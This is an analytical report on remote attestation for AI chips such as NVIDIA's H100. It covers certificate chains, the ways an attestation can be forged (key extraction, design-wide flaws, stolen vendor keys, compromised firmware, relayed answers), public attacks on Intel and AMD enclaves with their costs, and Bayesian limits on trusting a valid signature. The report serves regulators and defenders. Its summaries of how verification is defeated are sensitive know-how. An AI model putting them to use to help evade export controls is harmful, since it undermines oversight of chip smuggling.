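# Estimating the probability that AI chip attestations are forged, and how confidence in them should decay

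## What an AI chip attests and what an appraiser takes on trust

Attestation lets a computing device give signed information about itself to someone at a distance. Recent AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, can produce a statement of their identity, the firmware they have loaded (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and their security settings on request. The chip signs the statement with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Chipmakers built the mechanism for cloud customers, who wanted some assurance about machines they rent and never see. Export regulators and people who think about international agreements on AI have a different use for it, because they need to know about chips in buildings they do not control.

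The appraiser is the party that decides how far to believe an attestation. It may be a company, a regulator or a treaty inspectorate. Suppose a regulator queries a chip that a foreign cloud company bought three years ago and receives an attestation with a valid signature. For those three years, the private key has been in the company's building, where its engineers could open the server at any time, unobserved. The signature shows that someone used the right key, but the regulator cannot infer that the chip used it if the company has copied the key out of the chip. With a copy, the company can forge attestations that pass verification but contain false information about the chip.

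The probability that an attestation is forged, and how that estimate should change as the key ages, depend first on what the check covers. The appraiser takes everything else on trust.

### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a binding standard. NVIDIA, the American company whose chips appear throughout the debate on export controls, follows it in its attestation system.

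The attester is the device that produces the signed evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result, and a relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. An endorser vouches to the verifier for the device's ability to measure itself and keep its secrets, and a reference value provider gives the verifier the values that a device in good order should report. The manufacturer typically fills both of these last two roles.

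The appraiser is always a relying party, because it acts on the outcome, and in some arrangements it is also the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a result back and shows that result to the relying party. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. An appraiser that sees only a result cannot recheck the signature or apply a stricter policy, so it has to trust the verifier as well as the chip. It has one fewer party to trust if it runs the verifier itself.

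The same document distinguishes trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system one is choosing to trust. The owner of verification software chooses which manufacturers to trust, and the software applies that choice mechanically and returns pass or fail. It does not output a probability of forgery, which is a matter of trustworthiness.

### How a chip gets its key

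Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation chip. NVIDIA publishes little about the internals, so they worked from patents, a conference talk, a developer forum and messages they intercepted between the driver software and the chip.

In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses, which are circuit elements that can be set only once. Every chip gets a different key, and by design only a security processor inside the chip can read it. A different key, the attestation key, signs the chip's reports. The chip derives it at startup by combining the identity key with measurements of its firmware. Outsiders have to infer some of these details. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, described measurements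 of security fuses at this step, where the later version has measurements of firmware.

A public key does not show who holds it, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a statement signed by another party that the key belongs to a given holder. The H100 comes with a chain of five certificates. The chip's identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and an NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the identity key's certificate. The next three certificates up the chain are for the provisioner, the chip model, and NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate. No other key signs the root certificate, so the verifier must already have a copy it trusts.

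The higher a stolen key is in this chain, the more a thief can forge with it. With one chip's attestation key, he can sign false reports in that chip's name. With the chip's identity key, he can also certify new attestation keys, so he can keep forging reports after a firmware update changes the attestation key. With NVIDIA's provisioning key, he could certify chips that never existed.

Issuers respond to stolen keys by revoking certificates, which means withdrawing them before they expire. In the older method, the issuer publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which verifiers download periodically. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which NVIDIA's verifier uses, the verifier queries the issuer's server about each certificate and gets an immediate answer. Both methods work only after the issuer learns that something is wrong, so if a theft goes unnoticed,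 the certificate for the stolen key still passes the check. NVIDIA can revoke one chip's certificate with little disruption, but revoking a provisioner's certificate, which is higher in the chain, would invalidate the certification of every chip under it, including those of honest customers, so the company would probably hesitate to do it.

### One attestation from challenge to verdict

The steps below follow Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, with the challenge spelled out as attestation protocols usually have it.

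1. The verifier collects the certificate chain. Two of the certificates come from the chip and three from the driver on the host computer. A dishonest operator could tamper with the driver, so the verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and substitutes its own copy. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
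2. The verifier sends a challenge: a request for a report, together with a random number that it has picked for this one occasion. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce.
3. The chip assembles the report. It contains 64 measurement records, each holding a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the measured thing changes at all) of a piece of firmware or of a configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
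4. The chip signs the report, nonce included, with its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the attestation certificate and makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. From the version data the verifier works out which reference values apply. It downloads them from another NVIDIA service as signed files, checks those signatures against a second root certificate that it holds locally, and compares the measurements in the report with the values that the files allow.
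7. A mismatch means failure. If everything agrees, the verdict is a pass.

This procedure catches many kinds of cheating. Step 6 detects altered firmware, and step 1 detects an invented chip whose key the operator made himself. The procedure also relies on NVIDIA for nearly everything, since NVIDIA made the chip, signed the certificates, wrote the reference values and runs the server that answers revocation queries.

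### What the signature check assumes

In step 5 the verifier computes V(pk, m, σ), where pk is the public key, m is the report with its nonce and σ is the signature. The output is "accept" or "reject". With modern signature schemes, nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a σ that makes V accept a new report. This guarantee holds only while the private key is secret. None of the three inputs depends on where that key is or how many copies exist, so V gives the same output whether the signature came from the chip or from a laptop with a copy of the key.

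The appraiser therefore has to assume that the key never left the chip. The chip's physical construction protects the key, and the design has a stated threat model (the list of attacks it is supposed to withstand). In the model that Gu and colleagues describe, an adversary may control the host computer, tap the connection to the chip and try to load other firmware. Opening the chip's package and probing its internal wiring is out of scope, because dense packaging makes this difficult and the attempt may well destroy the silicon. Excluding this attack seems reasonable for the original purpose, where a cloud company would have to wreck expensive hardware to spy on a tenant. It is much less reasonable when the suspect owns the chips. An owner with thousands of them can ruin a few, has years to practise, and knows that researchers have already extracted attestation keys from other makers' processors.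 Export regulators deal almost entirely with devices that others own. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and remark that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not one that others own.

A second assumption is that the vendor's keys are safe. The verifier trusts the certificate chain because it trusts the root, and it trusts the reference values because a vendor certificate covers them too. Someone could steal the keys, or the vendor or a government with power over it could deliberately misuse them. An American regulator may not worry about deliberate misuse of NVIDIA's keys, but a treaty inspectorate that answers to several governments, some of them rivals of the United States, could not dismiss that risk.

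The appraiser also assumes that the firmware measured itself accurately. A chip starts in stages, and each stage measures the next one before handing over control. No earlier stage measures the first one, so the manufacturer vouches for it; engineers call such a component a root of trust. For a later stage, a matching hash proves that the chip loaded the firmware NVIDIA released, but that firmware can have flaws. Gu and colleagues made the same point in their 2025 version about secure boot, the mechanism that refuses unsigned firmware, which shows that firmware is authentic but not that it is free of vulnerabilities. Attestation also checks that the version is current, which helps against flaws that NVIDIA has found and fixed. It doesn't help against a flaw that only an attacker knows about, because the reference file lists the hash of the flawed version.

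Outsiders have limited means of testing any of this. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 with its protections switched on, 1,042 fields still returned values to the host, and no public document explains what most of the chip's registers do. An appraiser who trusts the design is therefore relying largely on NVIDIA's word, though neither fact is evidence of a vulnerability.

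### Freshness, and why it does not help against theft

Instead of stealing a key, an operator might try the simpler attack of recording a good report, selling the chip, and replaying the report whenever somebody asks for one. The nonce exists to stop this. An old report contains an old nonce, and the operator cannot swap in the new one without invalidating the signature.

If a nonce has 256 random bits and an operator has stored a billion old reports, each with a different nonce, the chance that one of them matches the new challenge is 10⁹ divided by 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁶⁸. Replay is therefore practically impossible, provided that the verifier draws its nonces at random and checks that each report contains the one it sent.

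Suppose instead that the operator has stolen the key. When a challenge arrives with a new nonce, he writes a report describing whatever chip and firmware the verifier hopes to see, copies in the nonce and signs it. The function V accepts, and the report matches the reference values because they aren't secret and he has copied them too. The nonce stops him from preparing the signed report before the challenge arrives, but he can still forge it afterward. A signature made a minute ago may come from a key that has been in the operator's possession for three years, and only the time in his possession bears on whether he has stolen it.

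The verifier's results also go out of date. In the passport model, the device can keep a result and show it again later, so an appraiser who accepts results needs to know when the verifier issued them and how long to rely on them.

### Where appraisers rely on attestation now

The practical case is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved chips there through third countries. In 2025 NVIDIA introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, mainly to help data-centre operators track temperatures, faults and idle hardware. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the operator installs a software agent on each server. The agent obtains signed measurements from the chip and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Checks run daily or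 on demand, and the operator can download reports of the results. In the terms of RFC 9334, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier. A government auditor who receives such a report sees only NVIDIA's result, not the evidence behind it, which is the chip's signed measurements.

The service attests only chips of NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It monitors the older Hopper chips without attesting them, even though the H100, the Hopper chip that Gu and colleagues examined, can sign reports. The service therefore doesn't attest much of the hardware in the known smuggling cases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and it named the H100, the still older A100 and a family of graphics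 chips.

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary product. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. NVIDIA has since moved towards requiring it. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early November 2026 computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to be official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the service, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* more cautiously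 referred to "some" overseas providers.

NVIDIA says the service reaches more than 100,000 chips but does not break that figure down by generation, so the service could attest considerably fewer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that the company named no starting date and no method for checking location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for operators who fail to comply. The lack of a stated method for checking location matters most here. NVIDIA's technical description applies the cryptographic check to a chip's authenticity and configuration, and a chip cannot detect its own location. An attestation can support the claim that a certain chip responded, but showing which country the chip is in requires other evidence, such as the timing of network signals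 or a site visit. NVIDIA says it will continue to make site visits.

Congress may soon turn a company's policy into a legal duty. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). That wording does not by itself require cryptographic attestation, and the department would have to decide how much weight to give a chip's signature. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

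The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By 11 November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the act into the final defence package. Congress had not yet released the text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

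## How an attestation can be false, what each attack costs and who can pay

Once a regulator relies on signed reports to find missing chips, an operator with something to hide has a reason to fake them. The obvious way is to steal a key, but there are others, and the methods differ widely in how many chips they cover, what the forger needs and whether the vendor can undo the damage.

### Five ways to produce a false attestation

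In a single-chip extraction, the forger copies one chip's private key and can then sign anything in that chip's name. The public examples required either physical access to the server or control of its software, and a chip's owner has both.

How many false attestations a forger can make with one stolen key depends on what the appraiser checks. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, points out that each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so a leak compromises only one processor's identity. But a network that admits any genuine processor will admit any number of impostors who share one key. If an export regulator instead keeps a list of chip identities and expects an attestation from each, the forger needs a separate key for every missing chip. This works only if the report identifies the chip. AMD's reports normally do, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead,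 2026) explains that AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the identifier, and an appraiser who accepts those certificates can no longer count chips.

After revoking the stolen key's certificate, the vendor can issue a new key, but this helps only if the same attack can't extract it. If the weakness is in the silicon, the owner can repeat the extraction. Nothing in the forged signature reveals the forgery, but an inspector might find marks on a server that someone has opened, or the appraiser might notice the same identity responding from two places at once.

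A design-wide break lets the forger sign for every chip of a model. In the strongest form, he could compute the keys of chips he has never touched, for instance from a secret that all of them share. In the public cases below, every chip of a model has the same weakness, but the forger must repeat the work on each one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found such a weakness in AMD's Milan server processors and needed only software to recover the secret seed from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. An operator who already controls thousands of these processors could repeat a software procedure on each with little difficulty. A firmware update can repair a flaw in firmware, whereas a flaw in the silicon stays until the operator replaces the hardware, and the forged reports show no trace of either.

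Such a flaw can affect more than one maker's products, because makers share code. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 flaw in the reference code for TPMs, the security modules in ordinary computers. A local attacker with elevated privileges could use it to obtain a certificate for a falsified attestation key without stealing anything.

A vendor's signing key lets a forger fake attestations for as many chips as a design-wide flaw would, and also certify chips that never existed. The forger needs access to the vendor rather than to any chip, and could get it through a network intrusion, a bribed employee or a legal order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from inside the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, and that the US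 government could demand it in secret. The essay admits that this is speculative. It cites more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023 (demands for records that forbid the recipient to mention them), which shows that secret demands are common but not that one has ever produced a signing key. There is firmer evidence that some attestation secrets exist outside the chips. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD maintains the seeds for the alternative keys that it offers to cloud companies. The repair is to revoke the vendor's certificate, which is disruptive. Any traces of the attack would be in the vendor's access logs, or in a report from a chip that the vendor's production records do not list.

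Compromised firmware can misreport itself even if nobody extracts the signing key. The chip's signature is genuine, but the report is false because the operator controlled the software that compiled it. Administrator access is often enough. AMD has disclosed a flaw that let a local administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The operator can do this on every vulnerable machine he runs. Of the five kinds of forgery, this is the easiest to repair, because the vendor can issue a fix and the appraiser can require reports to show it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists server fixes released in late 2025, each with a status bit that the appraiser can check. On recent AMD chips the signing key also changes with the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new. If the operator's earlier reports contain an outdated version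 number, that is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

Finally, the operator can borrow a genuine attestation by forwarding the appraiser's challenge to a chip elsewhere and presenting its answer as his own chip's. Everything in the report is true of the chip that signed it, and the nonce does not prevent the attack because that chip is answering a live challenge. Borrowing requires only a network connection and a cooperative chip, but if the appraiser tracks identities, it must be the very chip that the operator is supposed to have. To prevent borrowing, the verification protocol has to tie the report to the machine that presents it; patches and new keys do not help. The possible traces are an unexpected chip identity and a slow reply. A smuggler could similarly run an exported chip in a forbidden country and route its answers through its registered address. The chip's identity and firmware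 would be correct, but the appraiser would infer the wrong location.

### Public cases since 2018

Nearly all the public evidence concerns server processors from Intel and AMD. Both companies sell processors with protected areas that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read, and attestation is how a remote customer checks that the protection is on. Intel's versions are SGX and the newer TDX. AMD's is SEV, whose current form is SEV-SNP.

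The table lists well-known cases in which researchers extracted attestation keys or forged attestations. The entries for the 2019 and 2021 AMD cases follow Shen and Qin's account, and the times and costs for WireTap and TEE.fail come from the Ritual essay.

| Date | Case and product | Access | Reported cost and time | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Foreshadow: Intel SGX | Software | No special equipment | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
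| 2019 | First-generation AMD SEV | Software | No special equipment | Later chips tie the key to the firmware version |
| June 2020 | SGAxe: Intel SGX | Software | No special equipment | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
| 2021 | AMD SEV and SEV-SNP, three processor generations | Physical | Fault-injection equipment | Outside the threat model |
| December 2024 | BadRAM: AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | About $10 | Firmware update with a check at startup |
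| September 2025 | WireTap: Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Out of scope |
| September 2025 | Battering RAM: Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical | About $50 | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail: Intel SGX and TDX with DDR5 memory | Physical | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Out of scope |
| April 2026 | Fabricked: AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No special equipment | Acknowledged |
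| May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan processors | Software | No special equipment | First step fixed in 2021; no action on the second |

The costs cover parts but not the researchers' salaries, and the times cannot include building the equipment. The figures are also rough. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that gives three minutes for TEE.fail, while the Ritual essay gives fifteen. The difference would hardly matter to an owner who has unsupervised access to the server.

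*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports extracting attestation keys only from Intel machines. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers recovered signing keys that belonged to software running in the protected area, which breaks confidentiality but does not give the attacker AMD's attestation key. Secondary accounts are also imprecise about this. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, for example, credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD processors. An appraiser who scored AMD and Intel chips alike because of TEE.fail would be too harsh on AMD, although the Milan case soon gave a separate reason to doubt AMD's chips.

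AMD and the researchers disagree about how much the Milan case matters. Shen and Qin chained two attacks and reported the first to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that firmware updates have blocked since 2021. AMD replied that the second step required no action, since an attacker would have to carry out the first step before it. That answer is fair for a customer renting from a cloud company that wants its firmware to be secure and keeps it current, but poor when the owner is the adversary, because nothing obliges him to keep the update installed while he extracts the seed. Once he has the seed, according to Shen and Qin, he can forge reports for any firmware version, including the newest. The appraiser then can't rely on the version number in the report to confirm that the fix is present, as he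 normally would.

### What researchers have shown on AI chips

No case in the table involves extracting an attestation key from an AI chip. The closest result is part of TEE.fail. In a confidential-computing service, the processor and the graphics chip each produce an attestation, and the customer wants both. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation with a key they had extracted from an Intel machine. For the graphics chip, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They could then run AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek accurately summarised this as the extraction of keys that attackers can use to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that an NVIDIA key was extracted.

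A borrowed attestation deceives a cloud customer who only wants to know that his work is running on some protected chip, but an export regulator with a list of serial numbers needs a reply from a particular H100. To account for a missing chip, a smuggler must either relay the regulator's request to that chip and return its reply, or have the chip's key.

Whether the processor cases predict anything about AI chips is a matter of judgement. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 worked on memory modules that plug into the server's motherboard. An H100's memory is inside the chip's package, so the same equipment would not reach it. The Milan case is more worrying because AMD's design, like NVIDIA's, starts from a secret in fuses and derives versioned keys from it. Shen and Qin exploited a weakness in the protection of AMD's fuses. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA's fuses have the same weakness, but outsiders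 know too little about the chip's internals to rule it out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that anyone who extracts a chip's key could spoof its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for tamper protection that might have to withstand attackers "up to and including state-level actors". These are expert judgements about future requirements, not results of tests on particular chips.

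### Out of scope for the vendor

Intel and AMD generally class physical attacks as out of scope. Intel said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering with the memory's contents or replaying old ones. It said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. A month later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announced no mitigation, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives university researchers the same reply about a related attack.

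AMD and Intel have made some exceptions to this policy. Asad and colleagues note that after BadRAM, AMD added a startup check whose completion appears in the attestation report. Intel recommends an optional mode on its newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of its current processors, so TEE.fail will probably keep working on those processors for as long as people use them.

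Intel's verification service grades a processor by whether its owner has installed the security updates, and the highest grade is "UpToDate". When Intel treats an attack as out of scope, there is no update to install, so the grade doesn't change. Chuang and colleagues extracted their keys from machines with the "UpToDate" grade. Requiring that grade therefore excludes processors with known software flaws, but it doesn't show an appraiser who has opened the server.

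Asad and colleagues regard the recent attacks as confirming that physical attacks belong outside SEV-SNP's threat model. In their account, users must trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the silicon, but need not trust the same company's software. Schneier disagrees, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. For a tenant of a large cloud company, Asad and colleagues have the stronger argument. The company has a lot of business to lose, and an intruder carrying the attack equipment would have to get past its guards and cameras. The Ritual essay calls such an attack "loud" because it involves a chain of people, any of whom could talk.

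Like the case for NVIDIA's threat model, the argument fails when the suspect owns the machines. Intel advises those who rely on attestations to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. In an export regulator's case, the suspect provides that protection. Intel adds that platform owners can demonstrate which machines they control, and it has published a scheme that lets an operator sign a statement to that effect. Such a statement from a cloud company with a reputation to protect can somewhat reassure a customer, but one from the suspect doesn't help the regulator, whose concern is that the suspect controls the machines.

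### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

A price in dollars leaves out skill and access. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, comes with a scoring method that includes them. The evaluator gives an attack points for five factors and adds them up:

- elapsed time, from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months;
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for several kinds of expert;
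- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets;
- access, which the standard calls window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited to 10 for difficult;
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-built apparatus.

A total below 10 means an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more).

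TEE.fail scores very differently depending on who carries it out. The points below are illustrative, not an official evaluation. They assume that the original research took about six months, and that someone repeating it is technically skilled but not an expert and needs a week to assemble the equipment.

| Factor | Finding the method | Repeating it on one's own server | Repeating it in another company's guarded building |
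|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 18 |
| Band | Beyond High | Basic | Moderate |

The first total is sensitive to the guess about time. If the research took two months, the score for elapsed time drops from 17 to 7 and the attack is rated only Moderate. The other two totals are more robust, and they differ only because of who has custody of the chip. The attack, the skills and the tools are the same, but an owner's unlimited access adds no points, while an intruder's need to gain access adds ten. An export regulator can therefore learn very little from a certificate that was awarded on the assumption of a guarded building.

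Evaluators of smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, also face the problem shown in the first two columns, because cardholders own a device containing a secret they are not supposed to learn. Their version of the method scores finding an attack separately from using it. An appraiser of AI chips could do the same.

### Which attackers can afford it

The score rates the attack, and a separate scale can be used to rate the attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five levels of operational capacity as part of a study of how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models.

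| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading cyber institution, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
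| OC5 | Top cyber institution, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could carry out their attack with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. OC1 could afford the parts, but learning the technique perhaps takes the time available to OC2. Finding such a method took a university team of six, which is closer to OC3. A physical attack on the inside of an AI chip's package might need OC3 or OC4, but that is a guess, because nobody has published such an attack along with its cost. Stealing a vendor's root key from the hardware vault that holds it seems to need OC5 or a government with legal power over the vendor, and the government's route could be much cheaper.

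RAND did not design its levels for this purpose, and in one respect they make the defence look stronger than it is. The lower levels describe outsiders who start with no access to the target organisation, but a chip's owner already has physical access to the chip. A smuggler with an OC2 budget can therefore attempt attacks that RAND would expect only from a better-equipped outsider.

Published prices are also a poor guide to the minimum cost of an attack. Earlier research put the equipment for observing a server's memory bus at about $170,000, which only OC3 and above could afford. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 by finding cheaper instruments, and called the old figure vastly overestimated. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* had reported the same low figure for the older memory type a month earlier. An appraiser should treat any reported cost as the most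 the next attacker will have to pay.

### Fixed cost and cost per chip

An attack has a fixed cost F, for finding a method that works, and a cost c for each chip on which the forger then uses it. Forging for n chips costs

total = F + c × n,

and the average cost per chip is F/n + c. Here n is the number of chips that the operator wants to misreport, which may be far fewer than he owns.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a private method for extracting keys from an AI chip costs $5 million to develop, including laboratory time, salaries and ruined chips, and that each extraction then costs $500 in labour and lost use. A state that wants to misreport 10,000 chips would pay $10 million in all, or $1,000 per chip. A smuggler with 50 chips would pay $5,025,000, or $100,500 per chip, which is several times the price of an H100, so he would do better to buy more chips and hide those too.

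If forging is worth v dollars per chip to the operator, its total value exceeds its cost when n is greater than F/(v − c). With v at $10,000, the threshold is about 530 chips, which puts the state far above it and the smuggler far below it.

Losing chips to practice also matters less to an operator with a large stock. Ruining 20 chips while learning uses up 0.2 percent of a stock of 10,000, but 40 percent of a stock of 50. The labour is manageable at either scale. At the 15 minutes per extraction reported for TEE.fail, 10,000 extractions would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians, and 50 would take one technician a day or two. The state would find it harder to keep the technicians quiet than to supply the labour.

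The balance between the fixed cost F and the per-chip cost c depends on the kind of forgery. Stealing a vendor key has an enormous fixed cost but almost no cost per chip, so it suits an operator with a very large fleet, or a government that also wants to forge attestations for other people's chips. Falsified firmware and software attacks like the one on Milan cost little to repeat until the vendor or the appraiser responds, if either can. Borrowing an attestation requires the attacker to discover almost nothing, but each answer must come from a genuine chip that is free to give it, and such a chip is hard to find if the appraiser tracks identities.

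Publishing the extraction method lowers the cost per chip much more for the smuggler than for the state. Suppose researchers publish it and the fixed cost falls to $20,000, for equipment and some weeks of learning. The smuggler's average cost drops from $100,500 to $900 per chip, while the state's drops from $1,000 to $502. The threshold falls to three chips. A smuggler can get the same reduction before publication if someone sells him the method or offers extraction as a service.

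The appraiser therefore needs different evidence for the two suspects. A smuggler with 50 chips will probably forge attestations only after a method has become cheap, so the appraiser can watch conferences, security bulletins and criminal markets. A state with 10,000 chips can pay for a break and keep it secret, so the published record may not change when it succeeds. It can then reuse the method on every later shipment of the same chip model.

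## The probability of forgery and the limit on what a valid signature can prove

Because a break can stay secret, an appraiser has to judge a valid attestation without knowing whether this operator could have forged it. The "probability that the attestation is forged" can refer to any of three probabilities, and these can differ widely.

### Three probabilities that are easily confused

The forging capability, k, is the probability that an operator who wants to cheat can produce a forged attestation that passes verification. It depends on the chip's design, who has had custody of it, and the operator's budget.

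The probability that a particular attestation is false also depends on motive. A cloud company whose chips are all where they should be has no use for a stolen key, so its attestations are true even if k is high.

The probability that the operator is breaking a rule is a separate quantity, because many violations require no forgery. A chip that accurately reports its identity and firmware may be running a forbidden training job, or the operator may be using other chips for which nobody has requested an attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking the declared uses of chips and searching for undeclared uses as separate tasks.

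The undeclared part could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary work, but an attestation from a known chip is no evidence about them. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that eight proposals for international agreements concentrated on chips already under control and paid less attention to finding hidden ones. An operator who finds forgery too hard can use hidden chips instead, so a low k may shift cheating to those chips without reducing it.

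The chance of producing a valid signature without the key is far smaller than k. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. This calculation assumes the key is secret, so a 5% chance that the operator has the key makes k at least 5%, even if the chance of guessing a signature is 1 in 10³⁸.

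### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule connects k to the probability that an attestation is false. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War, called the rule the factor principle:

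odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. In Turing's example, which uses made-up statistics, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die from other causes. Before we know where a man died, the odds that his heart failed, called the prior odds, are 1 to 4. If he died in bed, the likelihood ratio is (2/3)/(1/4), or about 2.7. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 2 to 3, which is a 40% probability that his heart failed.

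### What one valid attestation proves

The same rule gives a limit on what a valid attestation can prove. The derivation is an illustration with two simplifying assumptions. An honest operator's chip always verifies, and a cheat (an operator whose chip is not what or where he claims) gets a valid attestation only by forging one. Then the probability of a valid attestation is 1 if the operator is honest and k if he is cheating, so

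odds of cheating afterwards = odds of cheating before × k.

The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 1/k. With k = 0.05, a valid attestation is 20 times more probable from an honest operator than from a cheat. With k = 0.5 it is only twice as probable, and with k = 1 it is equally probable from either, so the signature is no evidence of honesty.

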